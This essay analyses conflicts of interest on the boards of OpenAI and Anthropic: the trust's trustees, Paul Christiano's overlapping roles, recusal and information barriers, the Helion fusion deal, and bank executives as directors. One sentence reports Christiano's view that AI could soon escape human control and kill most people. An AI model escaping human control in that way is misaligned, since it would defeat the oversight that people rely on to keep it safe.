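Public criticism is different from passing on board information. The passage compared product launches that people outside OpenAI could follow, and Altman reportedly complained about the criticism and its timing, not about a leak. Toner had little inside knowledge of the ChatGPT release anyway, since she had learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. She would have broken her duty of confidentiality if she had described an unpublished safety test without permission, even to praise OpenAI.

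Toner's duty of loyalty is harder to apply. A director of an ordinary company who publicly preferred a competitor's conduct would struggle to explain how this helped the stockholders. But Toner was a director of a charity whose purpose was to make AGI benefit everyone, and a paper that encouraged all labs to be more careful could serve that purpose. Still, a director who plans to publish such a paper should let the other directors read it first so they can prepare for questions from a regulator, which doesn't require a veto over the text.

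### How Anthropic's trust chooses directors

Anthropic gave the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust the job of choosing most of its directors. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove directors but gives it no share of the profits. Anthropic announced in 2023 that its board had chosen the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and have since elected their own successors.

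The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before they choose a new trustee, according to an article in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by outside lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust. Executives can therefore influence, but not vote on, who picks their supervisors. The company can sue to enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The lawyers do not mention a similar right for the public, although the trust exists partly for the public's benefit.

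Anthropic announced that directors appointed by its Long-Term Benefit Trust had become a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. The trust's other three appointees were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Jay Kreps, a software executive. None of the four is an AI safety researcher.

Kreps resigned in May 2026, and loops presumes that a conflict of interest was the reason. His seat was still empty in early October, which left three directors from the trust and three others, so the trust's directors no longer had a majority. The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the matter.

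Accounts differ on whether the trust can do more than choose directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions. Anthropic's 2023 announcement and the lawyers' article mention only a right to advance notice of certain actions. According to loops, these actions include transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. If the trustees only get notice, they have to rely on the directors they elected to stop such a transfer. Anthropic had not disclosed the trust's full rules when the article appeared on October 22, 2026.

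The first trustees came largely from the safety and charity world. Besides Christiano, they were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, which supports effective altruism projects. Only Shah, the chair, remains. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed the others as of October 21:

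- Richard Fontaine, the chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July
- Christopher Stubbs, who had just filled one of two vacancies

Trustees are not allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic said that trustees "hold no equity in Anthropic, don't share in its profits", and are paid only for their time and service. A trustee therefore makes no money if the share price rises after a risky model comes out.

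These limits do not cover a trustee's other employers and funders. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $2.5 million in 2025 to spend at Matheny's discretion. Matheny has since left the trust, but the limits would allow a similar gift to a serving trustee's employer. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology, and the government could ask it about systems like Claude.

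The limits also do not cover the jobs trustees take next. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had become a trustee. According to Anthropic, he left the trust in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and government relations. There is no sign that he did anything improper. But a trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic has a reason to please its executives, even without owning shares. A rule that made trustees wait a year or two before joining the company would weaken that incentive.

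The lawyers wrote that trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, although Anthropic may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. Under the rule in the Illumina case, the directors the trust elects can probably brief the trustees too. A trustee who runs a think tank could therefore know about an unreleased model while his staff are advising the government on AI. In that situation, any confidentiality terms he has agreed to would matter more than the rule against owning shares.

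### Paul Christiano's appointment

The man who shared a house with Karnofsky in 2017 joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. By then Christiano had worked for OpenAI, a rival's trust and the government. The announcements by the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic establish these ties:

| Organisation | Christiano's role | Why it could matter at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Led alignment research from 2017 to 2021 | He may have to judge methods he helped to develop |
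| Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit | Founder | It might want OpenAI's money or access to its models |
| Anthropic | One of the trust's first five trustees, in 2023 | He may remember a competitor's confidential plans |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US agency | Senior technical adviser | He may know about weaknesses in competitors' models |

METR, an independent group that evaluates models from several labs, began as a team at ARC that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. Neither the Foundation nor Christiano mentioned a current role for him at METR when he joined the board. Having founded ARC gives him a weak tie to METR, but a board that hires METR should still know about it.

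The Foundation wrote that he "is a Senior Tech Advisor" at the government agency and would attend the company's board meetings as an observer without a vote. It also announced recusals that make sense only if he kept the government job. News reports differed from this account. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described the job in the past tense and gave him a seat on the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) described him as a former official who had headed the agency. The Foundation is the better source, since it appointed him.

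Christiano's two roles could easily have conflicted. CAISI evaluates advanced models, including their national security capabilities, while the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can hold back OpenAI's model releases. Without limits on these roles, he could have helped the government test an OpenAI model and then judged the same model as a director.

The Foundation announced that "as a Senior Technical Advisor" he would recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and from all model evaluations. These recusals apply to his government work. A federal criminal law, section 208 of title 18, already bars officials from taking part in matters that affect the finances of an organisation they serve as a director, so he may have had little choice about recusing himself from OpenAI-related matters.

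The second recusal is useful for OpenAI's competitors. If Anthropic gives CAISI an unreleased model to test, Christiano should not work on the evaluation. But he did such work before he joined the board, and he still knows what he learned from it. The Foundation also did not explain whether an industry-wide rule, such as a testing standard for every lab, counts as an OpenAI-related matter, though such a standard would affect OpenAI as much as its rivals.

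The Foundation did not announce that Christiano would recuse himself from any of his work for OpenAI. Suppose the safety committee discusses how OpenAI should respond to a critical report from CAISI. Christiano might know what his government colleagues think of OpenAI's explanations, which would be useful to the committee but improper for him to reveal. He might also want to protect his colleagues' reputation. If he recused himself from such discussions, OpenAI would lose the advice of one of its best-informed directors on the subject he joined to help with, but he could still take part in the committee's other safety reviews.

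Financial News noted that critics see AI companies' hiring of senior officials as an attempt to influence regulation. This criticism usually concerns officials who leave government and take their contacts with them. Christiano stayed in government, so the concern in his case is about holding two jobs at once, which the recusals address better than a waiting period would.

In his personal statement, Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He explained at length why he thinks AI could soon escape human control, which he said could kill most people. He did not mention CAISI, ARC or his time as an Anthropic trustee. The Foundation disclosed CAISI and ARC but not the Anthropic role, which was public in Anthropic's 2023 announcement. Nor did it say whether he kept any financial stake from his years as an OpenAI employee.

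### Whether shared beliefs are a conflict of interest

Christiano's blunt statement raises the question of whether a belief can itself be a conflict of interest. OpenAI's lawyer hinted at this in the Musk trial when she brought up Toner's published comparison of the labs in connection with the board's brief merger talks with Anthropic.

Strong beliefs can arguably create a conflict of interest, because they can bias a director's judgement at least as much as money can. A director who expects a catastrophe may dismiss good evidence that a model is safe. Directors who share that belief, along with friends and past employers, may be slow to notice one another's mistakes. They might even put the cause ahead of the organisation and think this is the honourable thing to do.

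Defenders of these appointments usually argue that a director chosen for a mission should believe in it. Trustees of Anthropic's trust have a legal duty to use their powers for responsible AI development, so a trustee who didn't care about the risks would be a strange choice. The Foundation praised Christiano as an independent voice and wrote that its governance is stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions.

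Treating beliefs as conflicts of interest would also be unworkable. If directors who worried about catastrophe had to sit out a vote on a risky model, only the unworried would decide, and their confidence is also a belief that could bias them just as much.

A director's beliefs are not a conflict of interest, but the ties that often come with them can be. A useful test is whether somebody outside the lab could reward or punish the director for a vote. Suppose two directors oppose releasing a model. One has read the safety tests and found them worrying. The other has read the same tests, but also runs a charity whose main funder is campaigning against the release. Only the second has a conflict, because voting for the release could cost her charity its income.

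By this test, Karnofsky had a conflict in 2017 because he ran a major funder, regardless of his views on AI. Toner's opinion of Anthropic was not a conflict by itself. Christiano's estimates of AI risk are not one either, though his government job can create a conflict.

Shared values also predict agreement less reliably than the critics suppose. In 2017, Open Philanthropy called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" with it, but it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely and wrote that it would not be surprised by later disagreements. Several people who shared those values later left OpenAI to start a competing lab.

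When a board's members all think alike, the remedy is to appoint somebody who disagrees, since recusal won't fix the problem. Self-electing bodies such as Anthropic's trust are at particular risk because trustees may choose successors who resemble them. So far the trustees have chosen people unlike themselves, which has displeased some people who worry about AI risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and that the founders can overrule it if the employees side with them.

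A director's strong beliefs are most likely to cause trouble over confidentiality. Christiano wants labs to share evidence about risks and work towards common safety standards. As a director, he can press OpenAI to publish a worrying test result. If the board refuses, he can't send the result to Anthropic or his colleagues at CAISI, even if he thinks the world needs it, unless a law allows or requires him to report it. A director who expects a catastrophe may find that rule harder to follow than one who only wants a customer's discount.

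## Recusal, information barriers and removal: what boards do about a known conflict

A board that knows about a conflict has six main tools, ranging from recording the conflict in the minutes to removing the director. The stricter tools prevent more harm but leave the board with less of the director's knowledge. Recusal controls voting well but does much less to control the flow of information.

### Six tools, from mildest to strictest

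A director of an AI lab might be married to the head of sales at a rival lab. The board could record the marriage and do nothing else. Her colleagues can then discount her opinion when she argues against a price cut, though they have to guess by how much. Disclosure places almost no burden on the lab, but she still reads every board paper and votes on every decision.

When a director with ties to a rival recuses herself, she takes no part in discussions or votes on matters that affect the rival. Recusal can also help in court, because Delaware law gives some protection to a deal in which a director has an interest if disinterested directors approve it knowing the facts. But the board loses her advice on those matters, and someone has to decide which matters require recusal. For example, she might stay out of a debate about suing the rival but take part in one about a hiring budget meant to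 attract its staff.

An information barrier also keeps board papers on certain subjects from the conflicted director. A Delaware board can't impose one without her knowledge, but she can agree to it. Staff then have to prepare two versions of the board papers, and she remains legally responsible for overseeing the whole company even though she sees only some of the information. Barriers often fail through carelessness, for example when a secret project appears as a line in the budget she receives.

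A committee of unconflicted directors, with its own lawyers, suits long negotiations such as a merger because the full board never sees the sensitive papers. It takes time and adds legal fees, and a small board may not have enough unconflicted members. It can also fail if the committee gets all its facts from an executive who wants the deal.

The lab can also ask the outside party to sign a confidentiality agreement. This works best with an investor, which expects some information and has a reputation to protect. In the study of activist hedge funds by Bishop and colleagues, leaks were concentrated in settlements without a confidentiality term. A rival would probably refuse to sign, and a husband's promise is hard to check. Even with a signed agreement, the lab would have to prove a breach.

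A director who resigns or is removed loses her vote and her access to new board papers, but she still remembers the old ones. In an ordinary Delaware company, the stockholders can remove a director, but the other directors can't. At OpenAI, the nonprofit can remove any of the company's directors, and Anthropic's trust can remove the directors it elects. Because removal is so severe, boards may avoid it and fail to take milder steps either, as apparently happened with Zilis at OpenAI in 2022.

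### Why recusal does not stop information

Boards usually send out papers several days before a meeting, and directors often declare conflicts when the meeting starts. By then a recused director may have read the price, the other bids and the lawyers' advice, and she will still know them if she leaves the room before the vote.

She can also learn from which meetings the board excludes her from. Suppose a lab is choosing between three chip suppliers and she is also a director of one of them. If the board asks her to miss a discussion of chips, she can guess that her company's bid is still being considered. If it lets her attend the next one, she can guess that the bid has failed.

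The lab can prevent these guesses by excluding her from every discussion of chips for a year, whether or not her company is bidding, so that her absence from any one meeting gives her no clue. But the board then loses her advice even on chip decisions that don't involve her company.

Recusal also comes late in a decision. Before the vote, a conflicted person may already have proposed the deal, chosen the negotiators and told the staff how much it matters, and so influenced the result without voting.

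### The Helion deal

OpenAI's dealings with the nuclear fusion company Helion posed a conflict of interest because Altman and Brockman had both invested in it. Altman has backed Helion since 2015 and chaired its board for years. In 2021 he put in $375 million, which Axios (2024) described as his largest personal investment. According to GeekWire, he testified at the Musk trial that he owned about a third of the company, a stake worth roughly $1.65 billion in late 2025.

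The energy supply agreement that troubled Zilis came before she left the board in March 2023. Both men disclosed their interests and did not vote, but she still had a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach, Local News Matters reported. She called the deal a "major bet on a speculative technology". The reports of her testimony don't give the price or the amount of power.

The two companies kept talking, and by June 2024 they were discussing power for data centres, with Altman reportedly recused. They signed an agreement that year. Altman testified that the agreement gave OpenAI the opportunity to buy power in the future, and that OpenAI had never bought or received any.

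He also proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. According to a House Oversight Committee letter to Altman (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal, the proposal valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Altman's stake would have risen to about $10 billion on paper. OpenAI refused to invest, according to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment* (2026), but obtained rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035.

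Those rights appear to come from a second agreement, in March 2026. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board* reported that the terms under discussion that month were 5 gigawatts by 2030, about the output of five large nuclear reactors, and a guaranteed 12.5% of what Helion produces. On March 23, Altman announced that he had left Helion's board because holding both roles had become untenable (Reuters, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership*, 2026). He kept his shares and said he would stay out of the negotiations.

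Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Altman what recusal had meant in practice. Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". Recusal normally covers the discussion as well. Under Altman's version, a chief executive can suggest a deal with his own company and argue for it, as long as others approve it. But he seems to have kept away from the details in 2026, since he testified that he knew of the March agreement but was not familiar with its terms.

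According to the House letter, the proposed investment "unnerved" some employees despite his recusal, and they avoided an internal chat channel about it because they feared their comments might end up in court. Even when a chief executive recuses himself from the vote, employees negotiating with a company he partly owns know that he can affect their careers.

Altman also could not separate what he knew in his two roles. He testified that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went on securing energy and computing, and he also chaired Helion's board until March 2026. He would have known how badly OpenAI needed power when he discussed sales with Helion's other directors. There is no evidence that he misused this knowledge, but recusing himself from the vote would not have prevented him from doing so.

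Recusal also did not stop him from gaining. According to Shopifreaks' summary of the Journal's reporting, Helion used OpenAI's purchase rights to attract other investors. Helion's valuation rose from $5.4 billion in January 2025 to $15.5 billion in June 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Fusion power startup Helion valued at $15.5B in $465M funding round*). OpenAI's interest probably helped, but it can't account for all of the increase, because Helion also had a contract to supply Microsoft and demand for electricity was growing.

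The safeguards had some effect, since OpenAI turned down an investment its chief executive wanted. Zilis's unease is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because she objected to the technology as much as to the conflict, and her partner was suing Altman.

Her doubts about the technology have held up fairly well. In 2024 Helion expected its seventh prototype to produce electricity that year. In September 2026 the company was hedging on when it would sell any (Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*). A week later it raised another $35 million despite uncertainty over its promise to supply Microsoft from 2028 (Stiffler (2026), in *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*). If OpenAI only has a right to buy power, it may lose little by never receiving any, but what it gave Helion for that right is not public.

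*USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (Stenlund, 2026) reported that the US Commerce Department also intends to invest $175 million in Helion. Christiano works for the department and has promised to stay out of OpenAI-related matters there. Whether that promise covers Helion, which may supply OpenAI, depends on how broadly he and the department interpret it.

Altman and Brockman were executives, so only some of this applies to non-executive directors. A non-executive who ran a power company could not assign OpenAI's staff to a deal or decide their bonuses, so recusal would remove more of her influence than of theirs. An information barrier would also work better because, unlike OpenAI's chief executive, she could do most of her job there without the energy papers. But her company's value might still rise when OpenAI announced a contract.

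### What OpenAI has promised

In March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale finished reviewing Altman's dismissal, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and additional board committees. The new board also created an audit committee to review conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman. The board did not disclose the details.

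In October 2025, OpenAI made more specific commitments, several of them relevant to conflicts of interest, in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). In return, the state agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring.

| Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Most of the company's directors are independent | The company's own board decides who qualifies |
| OpenAI has "robust" conflict-of-interest policies | The memorandum neither attaches the policies nor sets their minimum content |
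| Only independent directors serve on the committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance | The memorandum sets no separate test for them, so a customer's chief executive could qualify |
| Directors who sit on both boards have yearly training in their duties | The company's own chief compliance officer provides it, along with outside lawyers |
| The chair of the safety committee stays off the company's board | He may attend all its meetings and receives the information it regularly gets |

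The last commitment is almost the opposite of an information barrier. Kolter has no vote on the company's board, so he owes its stockholders no duty as a director, but he can see nearly everything its directors see. The memorandum also required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano's appointment in September 2026 seems to have met this requirement about a month before the deadline.

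California can enforce the memorandum in the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI can't end it without the state's consent. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before certain major changes, such as a change of control, but weakening its conflict policy isn't one of them. The nonprofit must approve changes to the company's governance guidelines, but this is a limited check because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

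Delaware's attorney general obtained commitments too. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions to the two states and called the result a substantial improvement on the company's first plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. A legal scholar told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made selling shares difficult, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the commitments.

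The House committee asked OpenAI to hand over, by May 22, 2026, every conflict policy it had used since 2015 and the audit committee's records. Outsiders had not seen the 2024 policy at the time of the request, so they could not check whether it defines recusal as narrowly as Altman did. They also had no list of the matters directors had recused themselves from. OpenAI could publish the policy and such a list without revealing commercial secrets.

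### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic published more about its governance when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists 33 exhibits, including the bylaws and the agreements that govern the trust and the founders' votes, but no conflict policy for directors. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts. Nasdaq requires a listed company to have a public code of conduct and independent review of deals with its insiders, even if it is a "controlled company".

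Anthropic has also limited which investors can choose directors. According to its registration statement, its strategic business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which normally carry no vote. A technology company that sells competing models can therefore own part of Anthropic without using those shares to elect a director. Anthropic then doesn't need to withhold board papers from a director representing that investor, although the investor may still learn a lot through its contracts, as Microsoft did with OpenAI.

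Employees other than the founders are due to receive a special class of voting stock, which they lose if they join a competitor. A similar rule that ended directors' terms when they joined a rival would have removed Hoffman from OpenAI's board as soon as he co-founded Inflection, but it would not have applied to Zilis, who had no known job at xAI.

The main structural safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares and have the power to choose directors. Before the listing, that power depended partly on shareholders. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust.

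### Two bank chief executives join OpenAI's boards

David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY had an obvious conflict when they joined OpenAI's boards in July 2026, because both banks buy from OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain's 2026 report. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement covers their careers and philanthropy, and credits Vince with accelerating BNY's investment in AI. It does not mention that either bank is a customer, how much either pays or whether the two men will recuse themselves.

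The announcement did disclose that Vince sits on an international advisory board of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator. The role is probably minor, but it connects an OpenAI director to a foreign government that regulates how banks use AI.

OpenAI wanted executives who had led large public companies as it prepares to sell shares, according to NeoFeed. That experience is a good reason to appoint them, and their banks' contracts are probably too small to justify keeping them off the board. Milder tools would cover most of the likely problems:

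- When OpenAI negotiates a contract with Nubank or BNY, recusal should be enough, provided the director concerned also stays out of the discussion and does not receive the papers.
- When a paper describes what a competing bank is building with OpenAI's models, the harm comes from reading it. OpenAI needs an information barrier, or at least to remove the customer's name.
- When OpenAI chooses banks to provide services for its share sale, Vince should stay out if BNY might bid.

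Security findings are more difficult to handle. If OpenAI found that an unreleased model could break into widely used banking software, Vélez and Vince would want to warn their engineers that night. They could not do so without the board's permission, and other banks could fairly complain if two banks got an early warning. OpenAI could solve this by agreeing in advance how to alert all affected banks at once.

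Recusal also becomes less useful as a board appoints more people with similar ties. Four of OpenAI's nine directors (Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez and Vince) run businesses that buy from it. If all four recuse themselves when the board sets prices for business customers, Altman and four others decide. If the plan also involves spending more on data centres, Ogunlesi should arguably recuse himself too, since his firm invests in them, which would leave Altman and three non-executives. The board could still act, because Delaware law allows conflicted directors to count towards the quorum, the minimum number who must be present. But five of the eight non-executives, whose job is to question Altman, would take no part in the decision.

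### Would strict rules leave boards ignorant of AI?

Strict conflict rules could leave labs with directors who know little about AI, because many of the people who understand it best have ties to a lab or its funders. Anthropic's trust, which forbids its trustees to hold shares in the company, recently chose a former central banker and, as Kahn reported, an astrophysicist. But the ban can't fully explain these choices, because plenty of university AI researchers own no Anthropic shares.

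Recusal has a similar drawback. OpenAI negotiated a $200 million data deal with Reddit while Altman held a large personal stake in Reddit. According to GeekWire, he testified that the two companies reached the deal in mediation after a threat to sue, and that OpenAI's directors wanted him involved because he knew the background best. If he had recused himself, a negotiator who knew less might have got OpenAI a worse deal.

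But a board can use a conflicted person's knowledge without letting that person decide. Altman could have briefed another negotiator about Reddit and answered questions before the directors discussed the terms without him. A conflicted director can do the same, as long as the other directors remember that the briefing may be biased.

A board also doesn't need every member to be an AI expert. OpenAI has put Kolter and Christiano on the nonprofit's board, where they can review safety without voting on the company's commercial deals. Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* proposes requiring AI start-ups to have a board committee on security and safety. A lab could fill such a committee with specialists and hire staff to help the remaining directors, who would still need to learn enough to challenge the specialists.

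The objection is therefore much stronger against rules about who may serve than against rules about what a director may read or vote on. A ban on anyone who had ever held a role at a competitor would have kept Christiano off OpenAI's board because of his time as an Anthropic trustee. OpenAI would lose almost none of Vélez's expertise by keeping him from reading about another bank's plans.
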